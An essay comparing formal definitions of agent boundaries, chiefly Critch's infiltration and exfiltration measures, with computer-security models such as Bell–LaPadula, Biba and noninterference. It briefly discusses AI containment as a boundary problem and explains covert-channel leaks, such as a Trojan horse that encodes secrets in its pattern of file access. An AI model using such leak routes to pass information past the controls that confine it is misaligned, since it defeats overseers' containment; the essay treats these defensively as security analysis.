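# Confidentiality, integrity and noninterference from computer security as models of agent boundaries

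## What an agent boundary is, and what a security policy is

An agent boundary is the part of the world that approximately separates an agent's inside from its environment causally. The standard example is a cell membrane, which lets nutrients, signals and waste cross at particular places and blocks most other things. In computer security, a security policy specifies which parties in a system may influence which others, or which flows of information are allowed.

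The ideas of an agent boundary and a security policy developed separately. Biologists have long written about membranes and self-maintenance, and in the 2020s some AI safety researchers began looking for a mathematical definition of a boundary that would fit a bacterium, a person and a country alike. Computer scientists started working on security policies in the 1970s, largely because armed forces wanted to keep files with different levels of secrecy on one shared machine. But both groups worry about much the same thing, that something will get out of the protected thing by a route it should not take, or that something will get in. Security researchers have exact definitions of these events, theorems about them, and a long record of systems that failed despite these. How much of that work still holds when the protected thing is an organism, a person, an institution or a software agent, instead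 of a program?

### Critch's definition

Most of the AI-safety writing on boundaries starts from a series of posts by Andrew Critch. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, gives six examples: a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. He means something like a membrane in a generalized sense, a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings physically or cognitively, and that an outsider could find without asking the system's opinion. Not every constraint or social norm qualifies. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, quotes a later, shorter definition from Critch that also covers regions of abstract spaces such as cyberspace.

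A later post, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives the mathematics, in which Critch splits the complete state of the world into four non-overlapping parts. The viscera, V, are the agent's inside, and the environment, E, is everything beyond the boundary. The boundary has two parts. The viscera mostly control the active boundary, A, which for a person would include the hands and voice. The environment mostly controls the passive boundary, P, which would include the eyes and ears.

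Time runs in steps, and a perfect boundary allows only two kinds of dynamics from one step to the next:

- the present V, A and P fix the next V and A;
- the present A, P and E fix the next P and E.

"Fix" here means fix the probabilities, since the world may contain chance. Critch calls the first kind of description a decision rule and the second kind a situation rule. The important feature of these rules is the four direct influences they leave out. E has no direct effect on the next V, so light reaches a brain only through the eyes. E also has no direct effect on the next A, which rules out a stranger seizing someone's hand and pressing the thumb to a phone. V has no direct effect on the next E, so other people learn a person's thoughts from what the person says and does, not by reading their mind. The least intuitive of the four is that V has no direct effect on the next P, so the inside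 can change what the senses register only by acting first.

Critch calls this arrangement an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that someone who knows the values of those variables learns nothing more about one part by observing the other. "Directed" refers to the separate inward and outward channels. Critch also requires that the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, because he wants to define a living system and not merely a sealed one. Only the separation matters for the comparison with computer security.

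Scott Garrabrant, whose Cartesian frames are a related model of an agent choosing within an environment, has criticized the split between A and P. In a comment under Critch's post, he agreed with most of it but found it especially unrealistic that a boundary should divide cleanly into two parts. Some features will seem to be controlled by both sides, or by neither. He would rather let the parts overlap, with one containing all the flow from the viscera and the other all the flow from the environment. Critch answered that one could break the boundary into very fine features and assign each to whichever side controls more of it, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. This produces a clean division, but the division may not be meaningful in a given case, and Garrabrant was not persuaded that it would pick out natural categories. Security engineers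 rarely face this difficulty, because whoever built the input and output ports knows which is which.

### Measuring what gets through

No real boundary is perfect. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's mathematics, gives the examples of airborne viruses that affect a person in ways the person cannot control and brain waves that spread into the surrounding fields. Critch therefore measures, in bits, how far a boundary falls short.

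The measure is based on mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss that nobody has looked at has one bit of it. Mutual information is zero when the two things are independent. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) notes, in its own model of how agents separate from their surroundings, that mutual information is highest when the state of one thing fully determines the other, and that it then equals the smaller of the two uncertainties. Conditional mutual information is the same average reduction when a third thing is already known. It is usually written I(X; Y | Z), where Z is the thing already known.

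Write V′, A′, P′ and E′ for the states one step later. Critch's two measures are then:

- infiltration: I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P), aggregated over time;
- exfiltration: I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E), aggregated over time.

When both are zero, Critch speaks of a perfect information boundary.

Because infiltration is conditioned on P, it counts only influence that did not come through the senses. For example, a lamp is on or off with equal probability and stays that way, an eye has already registered its state, and a brain takes its next state from the eye. The brain's next state and the lamp share one bit of mutual information, so the environment has influenced the inside. Infiltration is still zero, because once P (the eye) is known, E (the lamp) gives no further information about the brain's next state.

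Now suppose some influence bypasses the senses. E contains a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and is independent of the present V, A and P. At each step, the next V copies that bit with probability 0.1 and is otherwise set by a fresh coin toss, so it matches the bit with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If E is unknown, the uncertainty about the next V is one bit. Knowing E reduces it to about 0.993 bits, the uncertainty of a coin weighted 55 to 45. The infiltration is the difference, about 0.007 bits per step.

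That is a small number for an environment that writes directly to the agent's inside one time in ten. It is small because the other steps are coin tosses, and nobody looking at the next V can tell which steps were copies. If the viscera also recorded this, a full bit would recognizably arrive on a tenth of the steps, and the figure would be 0.1 bits, nearly fourteen times larger. Yet the environment would overwrite the same bit just as often. So a count of bits measures how much the outside reveals about the inside's next state. It is at best a loose guide to how much harm the influence does, because a single bit can determine whether a machine shuts down.

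Critch leaves the method of aggregation open, mentioning averaging, discounted averaging and taking the maximum. The choice can change which of two boundaries looks worse. A boundary might be sealed for 999 of 1,000 steps but let the environment's bit completely overwrite the viscera on the other step. Averaged over all the steps, this break-in scores 0.001 bits, several times less than the steady leak just described. By the maximum, it scores a full bit, far more than the steady leak. Someone concerned about slow erosion will want a different aggregate from someone concerned about a single catastrophic intrusion, and the definition of a boundary doesn't settle which is right.

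A deeper difficulty is that mutual information depends on how the environment behaves as well as on how the boundary works. If the copying mechanism stays the same but the bit in E is 1 on only one step in a hundred, infiltration drops from about 0.007 to about 0.0003 bits. If the bit never changes, infiltration is zero, even though the path from E into V is as open as before.

One remedy is to experiment instead of only observing. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes a measure in which the investigator intervenes at random on one of the two interacting systems and then checks how well the resulting distributions of responses can be told apart. Randomization justifies a causal reading because the difference in response then comes from the intervention, provided that nothing else in the experiment changed with it. In the example above,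 an investigator who set E's bit by tossing a coin would recover the 0.007 bits however rarely the bit changed on its own. The method requires someone to be able to intervene, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible or unethical with a person.

### The security vocabulary

In computer security, a subject is an active thing, such as a user or a program running on the user's behalf. An object is a passive thing that holds information, such as a file or a message. When a subject reads an object, information flows from the object to the subject, and when it writes to an object, information flows the other way. A security domain is a party or component whose actions and observations the policy treats as one unit, such as a single program or everyone in the accounts department. A label is a mark on data or on a subject that records its secrecy, its trustworthiness or both.

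A small firm might have a payroll file, a spreadsheet that an employee downloaded from an unknown website, and a lobby terminal for visitors. The firm could label the payroll file secret and the spreadsheet untrusted, and adopt two rules. Nothing from the payroll file may reach the lobby terminal, and nothing in the spreadsheet may alter the payroll file. The first rule concerns confidentiality, which requires that information not reach those who aren't allowed to have it. The second concerns integrity, which requires that data or behaviour not be corrupted, by untrusted influence or otherwise.

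These rules are policy, and the password checks, encryption and locked server room that enforce them are mechanism. Security engineers distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. A bug in the mechanism can let the lobby terminal display salaries despite the rule. A mechanism can also work flawlessly but enforce a bad rule, such as one that doesn't cover the printer. Critch's examples mix the two. A fence and a membrane are mechanisms, while the requirement that infiltration and exfiltration be zero is closer to a policy, since it rules out certain flows without specifying what stops them.

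Confidentiality and integrity can also require blocking the same flow, as in one of Critch's examples from Part 1. Cory has violent thoughts about his friend David and, following the norms around him, keeps them to himself. Critch remarks that this boundary can be seen as enclosing the violent part of Cory's mind or as enclosing and protecting the rest of the world. In security terms, the first view resembles confidentiality for Cory, and the second resembles integrity for David, who would otherwise feel threatened and react. Cory stays silent under both policies, but they protect different people, so different people would be entitled to waive them.

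Integrity is the looser of the two words, as the phrase "or otherwise" suggests. If the payroll clerk mistypes a salary, the file loses integrity with no outsider involved. Organisms can also be harmed from within. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a survey of writing on the subject, describes a boundary-based safety plan that could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer happens inside the Markov blanket and can ruin the viscera without any infiltration.

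Security textbooks usually add a third requirement, availability, which means that the system should keep working for those entitled to use it. Critch's measures have no direct counterpart to availability. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, a commenter asks whether destroying all of a person's food sources, without touching the body, would pierce the person's boundary. A defender of the concept replies that it almost surely would not, so a safety plan needs separate goals such as clean water and food.

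### Which links are already in the literature

Critch himself connects boundaries to computers. His original list of examples includes the firewall, and *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (Critch, 2022) discusses AI containment, the problem of confining an AI system so that it affects the world only through specific channels. Critch treats this as a matter of setting up a boundary between the system and humanity. He advises defining the boundary by information flow rather than preferences, because observers can often check information flow by counting bits of mutual information but can only infer preferences from behaviour. This fits computer security, where a policy for a payroll file does not depend on what the file's readers want.

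The compilation post compares an agent's exclusive ability to observe certain things to a read privilege on a computer, and its exclusive ability to control certain things to a write privilege. It also points to Mark Miller's work on object capabilities, an approach to secure programming in which a process can use only resources it has explicitly been given access to. Allison Duettmann's *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* (2023) draws a general parallel between an older security tradition and the newer safety work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies security models directly to AI agents.

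The closer correspondences are inferences, not published results. The main one pairs exfiltration with a failure of confidentiality and infiltration with a failure of integrity. Another treats the viscera and the environment as two security domains that are permitted to interact only through the active and passive boundaries. Both are natural readings of Critch's definitions, but he does not state them, and similar terminology is not enough to make a theorem about computers apply to organisms.

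Agent boundaries and security policies may differ in at least two ways, one of which is who decides where the boundary lies. In security, the policy's designer decides what counts as a domain. In the 2026 paper on causal information exchange, an agent's boundary is likewise part of the experimenter's specification. But Critch thinks boundaries probably match real divisions in the world better than preferences or utility functions do. If he is right, a policy could be mistaken about where an agent ends in a way that a policy about payroll files could not be mistaken about its domains.

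The other concerns influence that arrives through permitted inputs. Security engineers call the inputs that an attacker can openly reach the attack surface, and an unintended path that leaks information or carries influence a side channel. Infiltration is, roughly, a measure of side channels into the agent. One commenter on the plain-language account of Critch's work rightly objects that knowing an attacker can hijack you only through the attack surface does not help much. A swindler who talks a pensioner out of her savings causes no infiltration, because his words reach her through her hearing, which is a permitted channel. The defender who answered the question about food concedes something similar, calling manipulative advertising a weak point of the concept. A policy that protects an agent therefore has to restrict what may pass through the permitted channels too, and it can do so only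 if it distinguishes messages by source, secrecy or trustworthiness.

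## Bell–LaPadula for what leaves an agent, Biba for what enters it

Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) began the most influential attempt to define security mathematically for shared military computers. Their model, developed at the research corporation MITRE, deals with secret information getting out. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed it to deal with untrustworthy information getting in. Applying both models to an agent cuts it off from the world, even though together they seem to offer a ready-made account of exfiltration and infiltration.

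### Levels, compartments and the Trojan horse

*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) describes the labelling system that armed forces already used for paper documents. The levels run from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. Some documents also belong to compartments, subject areas such as nuclear weapons that require a separate clearance. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. Sometimes neither label dominates. In an example from *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (Karger, Austel and Toll, 2000), someone with a top secret clearance but no nuclear clearance may not read a document marked secret and nuclear.

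Write sec(x) for the secrecy label of x, and read ≥ as "dominates". Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restates the model precisely. Its two main rules are roughly these:

- the simple-security rule (no reading up): a subject s may read an object o only if sec(s) ≥ sec(o);
- the star rule (no writing down): s may write to o only if sec(o) ≥ sec(s).

"Star" was a placeholder, and nobody thought of a better name before publication.

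The first rule is the ordinary rule for paper documents. The second is needed because a program, unlike a pen, can do things its user doesn't know about. Suppose the payroll clerk at the small firm runs a downloaded program that prints payslips. The program reads the payroll file, which the clerk is allowed to read, but also secretly copies the salaries into a file that the lobby terminal displays. A program like this, which does something harmful under cover of something useful, is called a Trojan horse. Visitors are allowed to read the lobby file, so they see the salaries even though nobody has read up. The star rule stops the copying, because the program runs at the clerk's level and the lobby file is below it.

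The protection extends to chains of reads and writes of any length. If a subject s reads x and writes y, then sec(y) ≥ sec(s) ≥ sec(x), so each step moves information to the same level or a higher one. The Trojan horse can still ruin the payroll file, as Karger and colleagues point out, but it can't disclose the contents. Bell and LaPadula exempt some "trusted subjects" from the star rule, trusting them not to abuse the exemption.

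In 1976 Dorothy Denning stated the same idea more simply and generally. By Landwehr's account, her model has objects that hold information, processes that move it, a set of security classes, an operation for combining two classes, and a relation specifying which classes information may flow between. Under mild assumptions the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class above both and a highest class below both. A report that mixes secret nuclear information with secret NATO information gets the lowest class above both, which is secret with both compartments. The model requires only that information never flow against the ordering.

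Denning also counted information flows that don't copy the secret itself. If a program copies z into y only when x is true, someone who sees y change learns something about x. Agents often leak information this way. For example, a card player who folds shows nobody a card, but the other players learn something about the hand.

### Biba's three policies

Bell–LaPadula does little for integrity. Its star rule prevents a top secret program from writing to a public file but allows an unclassified program to write to a top secret one. Biba's report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but military logistics in an emergency depend on its accuracy. No single secrecy level would let everyone read the database while letting almost no one change it.

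Biba therefore adds a second label, the integrity level, which reflects how much damage tampering could do. He reuses the names of the secrecy levels, which Landwehr calls unfortunate, since information with "top secret" integrity may not be secret. Under Biba's definition, a system has integrity if others can trust it to stick to a definite code of behaviour, whether or not the code is good.

Biba classifies threats using a person as an example. Someone can attack you directly, by stabbing you, or indirectly, by poisoning your food. He also lists suicide and neglect of one's own health, but leaves such internal threats to program verification. His three policies differ mainly in how they treat indirect attacks. The notation int(x) means the integrity level of x.

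**Strict integrity** lets a subject s read an object o only if int(o) ≥ int(s), and write to o only if int(s) ≥ int(o). The read rule keeps lower-integrity objects from corrupting s, and the write rule keeps s from corrupting higher-integrity objects.

**The ring policy** keeps the write rule and drops the read rule. A subject may read anything but is responsible for checking what it reads.

**The low-water mark** policy also lets a subject read anything, but after each read, the subject's integrity level drops to the object's if the object's is lower. If a program at level 3 reads a file at level 1, it drops to level 1 and may no longer write to anything at level 2 or 3.

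Biba recommended strict integrity for Multics, the time-sharing system that the US Air Force was trying to secure, with the ring policy as a fallback where strict integrity proved too cumbersome. Strict integrity is the policy now generally known as the Biba model, as Millen (2011), in *Biba Model*, notes. It is Bell–LaPadula with the inequalities reversed:

| | Bell–LaPadula | Biba's strict integrity |
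|---|---|---|
| s may read o only if | sec(s) ≥ sec(o) | int(s) ≤ int(o) |
| s may write to o only if | sec(s) ≤ sec(o) | int(s) ≥ int(o) |
| Information moves only to | equal or higher secrecy | equal or lower integrity |
| Boundary failure it addresses | exfiltration | infiltration |

The last row is the pairing inferred earlier, and the match is imperfect. Critch's exfiltration leaves out whatever passes through the active boundary, such as speech, but the star rule applies to everything that goes out. Strict integrity likewise applies to everything that comes in, including what comes in through the eyes. (Whether integrity really is confidentiality in reverse is a separate dispute, taken up later with Clark and Wilson's work.)

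### The sealed agent

Suppose now that a policy protects an agent in both ways. Treat the viscera, V, as a subject and the environment, E, as an object. It seems natural to put V higher on both scales, since its contents are private and it matters more than most things that nobody tampers with it. So sec(V) > sec(E) and int(V) > int(E). The rules then give the following:

- To read E, V needs sec(V) ≥ sec(E), which holds, and int(V) ≤ int(E), which fails.
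- To write to E, V needs int(V) ≥ int(E), which holds, and sec(V) ≤ sec(E), which fails.

So Bell–LaPadula alone lets the agent watch but not act, while strict integrity alone lets it act but not watch. Under both, it can do neither, and if E is also treated as a subject, E can't read V or write to it. This is an inference from the two sets of rules, not a published result, though it requires only the four comparisons above.

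An embassy, for example, holds secret cables and follows procedures that outsiders must not corrupt, in a city that is neither secret nor especially trustworthy. Strict integrity forbids the staff to read a local newspaper, because it might mislead them. The star rule forbids them to refuse a visa, because the refusal would reveal something about the contents of their files. This embassy would score perfectly on Critch's measures, with zero infiltration and zero exfiltration, but it couldn't perform any of an embassy's functions.

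Giving the boundary its own labels does not help. The passive boundary, P, carries information from E to V. Integrity must not rise at either step, so int(E) ≥ int(P) ≥ int(V), which contradicts the assumption that V is more trusted than E. The active boundary, A, has the same problem with secrecy, since a flow from V through A to E requires sec(V) ≤ sec(A) ≤ sec(E).

Rushby (1992) proves in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that ordered levels can express exactly the transitive policies, in which X may influence Z whenever X may influence Y and Y may influence Z. Ordered levels therefore can't express Critch's boundary, which isn't transitive because V may influence E through A but not directly.

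When an agent perceives and then acts, information flows in a loop from the environment through the agent and back to the environment. Secrecy can't fall at any step of the loop, and it must end at the level where it started, so it can't rise either. Likewise, integrity can't rise at any step, so it can't fall. Every part of the agent on the loop must therefore have the same labels as the environment. Fixed labels can give extra protection only to parts that don't help turn what the agent sees into what it does. A diary that its owner writes in but never consults can be more secret than the environment. A genome can have higher integrity, roughly speaking, because it shapes the body but hardly changes in response to what the body meets. Fixed labels can't give extra protection to the part of a mind that deliberates, which is presumably the part most people want to protect.

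People with clearances can work under Bell–LaPadula partly because the star rule depends on a subject's current level, which may be lower than its clearance. A general cleared for top secret can log in at the unclassified level and write a press release. This is safe only if the new session starts without the secrets of the old one, which is easy to arrange for a program but impossible for the general, who remembers them.

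Real systems ran into much the same trouble. Landwehr thought the main problem with Bell–LaPadula was what it disallowed. Designers had to choose between severe limits on what a system could do and heavy reliance on trusted subjects, and the model gave little guidance about which programs to trust. He also reported Bonyun's view that strict integrity would be too constraining to be useful. Karger and colleagues complained that Biba's read rule excludes even a program built to check untrusted input. Once such a program had been independently evaluated, they would give it one integrity level for reading and a higher one for writing. An agent also needs authorized exceptions of this kind, which a later section discusses as declassification and endorsement.

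### Loosening the rules

Biba's low-water-mark policy lets the embassy read a newspaper, but the embassy's integrity level then drops to the newspaper's, and staff can no longer amend their own trusted records. Biba calls this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a subject can sabotage its own work by reading something, and only reinitializing the subject can raise its level again. A program can restart from a clean copy, though it loses what it has learned. An organism has no clean copy, so reading lower-integrity input would lower its level permanently. The embassy also still can't send an applicant a visa refusal, because Bell–LaPadula's star rule continues to forbid writing to a lower confidentiality level.

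The label also overstates the damage, because it records the worst thing that could have influenced the subject, even if it did no harm. Biba describes a variant that blocks nothing and only keeps this record for later audit. That may be useful on a computer where most files are clean, but if applied to people it would give everyone past infancy the same lowest rating.

The ring policy, which is closer to how agents operate, lets V read anything but prevents anything less trusted from writing to V. It matches Critch's infiltration better than strict integrity does, because it forbids direct tampering without restricting influence through the senses. The counterpart for secrecy keeps the simple-security rule and drops the star rule. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* compares the two relaxations and finds that each gives up protection against indirect attacks.

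With both relaxations, V can look at E and act on it, but E can neither read V nor write to it, which rules out mind-reading and brain-tampering. This is nearly Critch's boundary and, like that boundary, it leaves the permitted channels unguarded. The swindler can still get the pensioner's savings, and a Trojan horse among the embassy staff can still walk out and tell a journalist everything. The strict rules prevent this only by sealing the agent off, and no choice of levels gives anything in between for the parts of an agent that both perceive and act.

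### What counts as looking

All of these rules rely on a shared understanding of reading and writing. Bell and LaPadula describe observation as extracting information from an object and alteration as inserting it, but as Rushby noticed in 1986, they define neither formally. His 1992 report explains that someone could therefore swap the meanings of the two words. The simple-security rule would then let subjects alter only objects at or below their own level, and the star rule would let them observe only objects at or above it. A visitor at the lobby terminal could read the payroll file and the payslip program could post salaries in the lobby, yet the system would still satisfy the model. Defenders of the model reply that an implementation has to represent it faithfully, but Rushby points out that they have no formal definition of "faithful".

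The model's main theorem, the Basic Security Theorem, doesn't rule out such readings either. It establishes, in effect, that a system is secure if it starts in a secure state and every step preserves security. Rushby reports that John McLean proved essentially the same theorem for a model with the star rule reversed, in which subjects may move information only from higher levels to lower ones. The theorem would hold for almost any property of a system's states, so it can't show that Bell and LaPadula chose the right one.

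A leak can also occur when the words have their usual meanings. In an example that Rushby describes, a Trojan horse reads a secret file and then encodes the secret in its choice of which unclassified files to open from a set. It closes the secret file, lowers its level, checks which files it has open, and writes the secret somewhere public. With ten files, it can leak ten bits at a time. The model permits every read and write, but the secret travels through the system's table of who has access to what. The model doesn't treat that table as an object, so consulting it doesn't count as observing anything.

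Biba was more careful on this point. In his report, a subject observes information if testing it can lead the subject into different states, and modifies information if it changes the result of a later observation. These definitions depend on effects rather than the names of operations. Rushby's own repair, covered later with reference monitors, adds conditions that tie the two words to what the machine does.

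The gap is more serious for agents than for machines. An engineer can go through a computer's instructions and list the ones that read, but nobody has such a list for an organism or an institution. Anyone applying Bell–LaPadula must therefore decide without its help whether, for example, a thermal camera aimed at a house observes the family inside. Similarly, an embassy could inspect every document that leaves the building, and the number of windows lit at midnight could still show the city that something had gone wrong.

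## Noninterference: a boundary defined by effects

A policy about reading and writing documents misses the lit windows because nobody thought of a window as a way to read a file. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) proposed describing effects instead of listing kinds of access. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. This definition covers influence through any route, including a file, a table of permissions or an error message.

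Rushby prefers noninterference to access rules for two reasons. Access rules describe one mechanism for keeping secrets, so they don't help where that mechanism isn't enough, and a system can satisfy them under a perverse reading. A noninterference policy doesn't mention any mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer also wanted the policy to come from the people who use the system, so their first step is to find out what that community needs. Only the last step, the proof, is purely mathematical. They used "system" broadly enough to include one with no computers, which makes noninterference a better candidate than Bell–LaPadula for embassies and organisms.

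### The machine and the purge

Rushby's version of the definition is easier to work with. A machine has a set of states, including a starting state s₀, and a set of actions. Performing action a in state s moves the machine to the state step(s, a) and returns the result output(s, a). The state that the machine reaches from s after performing a sequence of actions α is run(s, α). Each action a belongs to one security domain, dom(a), which performs the action and receives its output. The policy is a relation that specifies which domains may influence which, and every domain may influence itself.

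The function purge(α, v) takes a sequence of actions, deletes every action by a domain that may not influence v, and leaves the rest in order. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

The left side is what a domain sees when it performs the action a after the actual history, and the right side is what it would have seen if the forbidden domains had done nothing. Rushby suggests thinking of a as an experiment by which the domain tries to learn about the history. The machine is secure if no experiment can detect what the forbidden domains did.

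Applying the definition still takes judgment, because someone has to list the outputs. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes everything the system tells its users, and they don't try to describe the other ways users can presumably learn things. So someone who leaves the windows out of the embassy's outputs can "prove" the embassy secure. But listing what people in the street can perceive is probably easier than listing every route by which a secret could reach them.

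In Rushby's machine, a domain observes something only when it acts, whereas people in the street can see a building's windows without doing anything. Other researchers attach observations to states instead of actions, so each domain has an observation in every state. *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2008) shows that the two versions are equivalent under a suitable translation, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

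### A shared counter

Suppose two domains, High and Low, share a counter that starts at zero. Either can add one to it. Low can also check whether the count is even or odd, but cannot read the count itself. The policy lets Low influence High but not the reverse.

If High adds one and Low then looks, Low sees "odd". Purging the history for Low deletes High's action, and the answer becomes "even". Noninterference requires the two answers to match for every sequence of actions, so this one mismatch makes the machine insecure. A tester could easily miss it, because if High adds one twice, the answer is "even" with or without the purge. High can use the mismatch to send Low information one bit at a time, adding one for yes and nothing for no.

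We can repair the machine by sending High's additions to a high counter and Low's to a low counter. When Low looks, it now learns only whether the low counter is even or odd. When High looks, it learns whether the total of both counters is even or odd, which the policy allows. This machine seems secure, but testing cannot prove it because there are infinitely many sequences of actions.

### Unwinding: checking one step at a time

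Goguen and Meseguer published a method of proof in 1984, known as unwinding, that replaces the infinitely many sequences with conditions on single steps. For each domain, the prover chooses which states "look the same" to it. In Rushby's formulation, that choice has to meet three conditions:

- **Output consistency:** if two states look the same to a domain, then any action by that domain has the same output in both.
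- **Step consistency:** if two states look the same to a domain, they still look the same to it after the same action happens in both.
- **Local respect:** if a domain may not influence another, its actions never change how the state looks to the other.

For the repaired machine, let two states look the same to Low if the low counter has the same value in both. Output consistency holds because the result of Low's look depends only on the low counter. Step consistency holds because an addition by Low raises the low counter by one in both states, and no other action changes it. Local respect holds because High's additions change only the high counter. The conditions hold trivially for High, since both domains may influence it and the purge deletes nothing. In a formal proof, High's relation can be defined so that only identical states look the same to it.

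Induction on the length of the sequence shows why these conditions are enough. The full run and the purged run start in the same state. When an action appears in both, step consistency keeps the two states looking the same to Low. When an action appears only in the full run, only that run moves to a new state, and local respect guarantees that Low can't tell the new state from the old one. The final states therefore look the same to Low, so output consistency gives Low the same answer in both runs.

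The method also locates the fault in the original machine. Low's look distinguishes an even count from an odd one, so by output consistency the two cannot look the same to Low. High's addition turns an even count into an odd one, so that action violates local respect.

Rushby also proves the converse, that if a machine is secure, some choice of what looks the same to each domain satisfies all three conditions. One choice that works for every secure machine is to treat two states as looking the same to a domain if no later sequence of actions, ending in one of the domain's own, would give it different outputs. The method can therefore be used to prove any secure machine secure, and a failed proof means that either the prover chose the wrong definition of what looks the same or the machine is insecure.

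### Both directions at once

Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users isolated if the group doesn't interfere with everyone else and everyone else doesn't interfere with the group. The first condition corresponds closely to confidentiality, since the group's secrets are safe if it can't affect what outsiders see. The second corresponds closely to integrity, since outsiders can't corrupt the group if they can't affect what it sees, though Goguen and Meseguer don't use either term here. Noninterference covers both conditions with one definition by swapping the domains, whereas Bell–LaPadula and Biba needed two kinds of label.

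The repaired counter machine has confidentiality for High but not integrity, because Low's additions can change what High sees. If High's look reported only on the high counter, High would have both, and the same three conditions would prove it. (This is integrity only against outsiders, so it doesn't cover the payroll clerk's typing errors.)

Applied to an agent, isolation again seals the viscera off from the environment. Rushby points out that policies that aren't transitive, such as one that lets V influence E only through A, have no useful meaning under the definition above. The purge deletes everything V did, so the definition requires that E be unable to detect V's activity by any route, including the permitted one through A. Researchers later changed what the purge deletes to allow for permitted crossings.

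### Noninterference and bits

Critch's measures allow influence through the boundary, so the fairest comparison with noninterference is over a single step with the boundary held fixed. In a deterministic world, the effects-based requirement is that any two states that agree on V, A and P lead to the same next V and A, however much their environments differ.

If this requirement holds, infiltration is zero whatever the states' probabilities. If it fails, there are two states that differ only in E but lead to different next states of V or A. If each of these has a probability of one half, infiltration is exactly one bit. So the requirement is equivalent to zero infiltration under every probability distribution. The measure in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, by contrast, uses one given distribution over histories of the world. The equivalence is an inference from the two definitions, not a published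 result.

Infiltration is zero when the environment never varies, so a pacemaker that accepts radio commands from anyone has zero infiltration if nobody ever transmits one. It still fails noninterference, because one of the possible input sequences includes a command that stops the heart. Someone worried about attackers should prefer noninterference, since an attacker chooses the inputs, but a biologist studying how well a cell keeps itself separate in its usual habitat might reasonably prefer infiltration.

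But noninterference is all-or-nothing, and few real systems satisfy it. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), notes that most systems tolerate some forbidden influence, such as messages about how much storage is free, because removing it would reduce performance too much. Living things also fail the test. A person warms the room she sits in, so an observer with a good thermometer can detect activity inside her. She fails just as someone whose every thought appears on a screen would, although counting the bits each person leaks can distinguish the two.

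In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen (1987) related the two approaches by proving that if one user doesn't interfere with another, the first user's inputs and the second user's output have zero mutual information, provided that the first user's inputs are independent of everyone else's. This condition is needed because two clerks who follow the same timetable will have correlated inputs even if the computer passes nothing between them.

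The converse is false, and Millen's counterexample is similar to the shared counter. Three users can flip the same bit, and one of them, the observer, reads it to try to learn about the flips of another, the sender. Deleting one of the sender's flips always changes the bit, so the sender interferes with the observer. But if the third user is as likely to make an odd number of flips as an even number, and the observer knows nothing about those flips, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the sender does, so the observer gets no information about the sender.

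In other cases, the amount of information that gets through depends on how well the observer can predict everyone else's flips. Millen measures this amount by the channel's capacity, the largest mutual information the sender could achieve by any pattern of behaviour. If the number of flips by everyone but the sender is even with 90% probability, the capacity is about 0.53 bits per observation. If the observer knows the others' flips, the capacity is one bit. Millen calls noninterference pessimistic because it treats the attacker as if he might know or control what everybody else does.

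Capacity could also be used to repair infiltration, though Critch doesn't propose this. One could take the maximum over everything the environment might do, rather than use its actual behaviour. The bit that the viscera sometimes copy would then keep its score even if it never changed in practice, just as it does when an investigator sets it at random. The pacemaker would score well above zero. The measure would still be graded, but its user would have to specify what the environment can do.

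### Machines that toss coins

The purge condition compares two outputs, so it assumes that each sequence of actions has only one possible result. If Low's look returned a random digit, the same history could give 3 on one run and 8 on the next. The difference wouldn't reveal anything about High, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from a difference that High caused.

Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference, published in 1987, deals with this by comparing possibilities. By McLean's account, it starts from any history the system could produce and lets someone insert or delete High's inputs at will. For each alteration, there must be another possible history that contains the altered inputs and differs otherwise only in High's outputs. Whatever Low sees, High could have done something else. (Researchers have a family of related definitions based on what Low can deduce, which a later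 section covers.)

But "could have" includes things that almost never happen. McLean describes a system with a command that prints either High's last input or a random string. The system satisfies generalized noninterference because any string it prints might have been the random one, but it is clearly insecure. Suppose the input is a four-digit PIN, all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, and the system prints the real one half the time. After one printout, Low's chance of guessing the PIN rises from 1 in 10,000 to slightly over 1 in 2. If Low repeats the command and gets the same number, the chance rises to about 99.99%.

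McCullough himself rejected the definition for a different reason. It isn't composable, so two systems can each satisfy it while the system formed by connecting them does not. This would be a serious weakness in a theory of agents, since organisms consist of cells and institutions consist of people. Noce (2014), in *Noninterference Security in Communicating Sequential Processes*, argues that any extension of noninterference to nondeterministic systems should be at least as strong as the original definition for deterministic ones. He proposes a definition that is equivalent to the original for deterministic systems, and shows that McCullough's is weaker than his.

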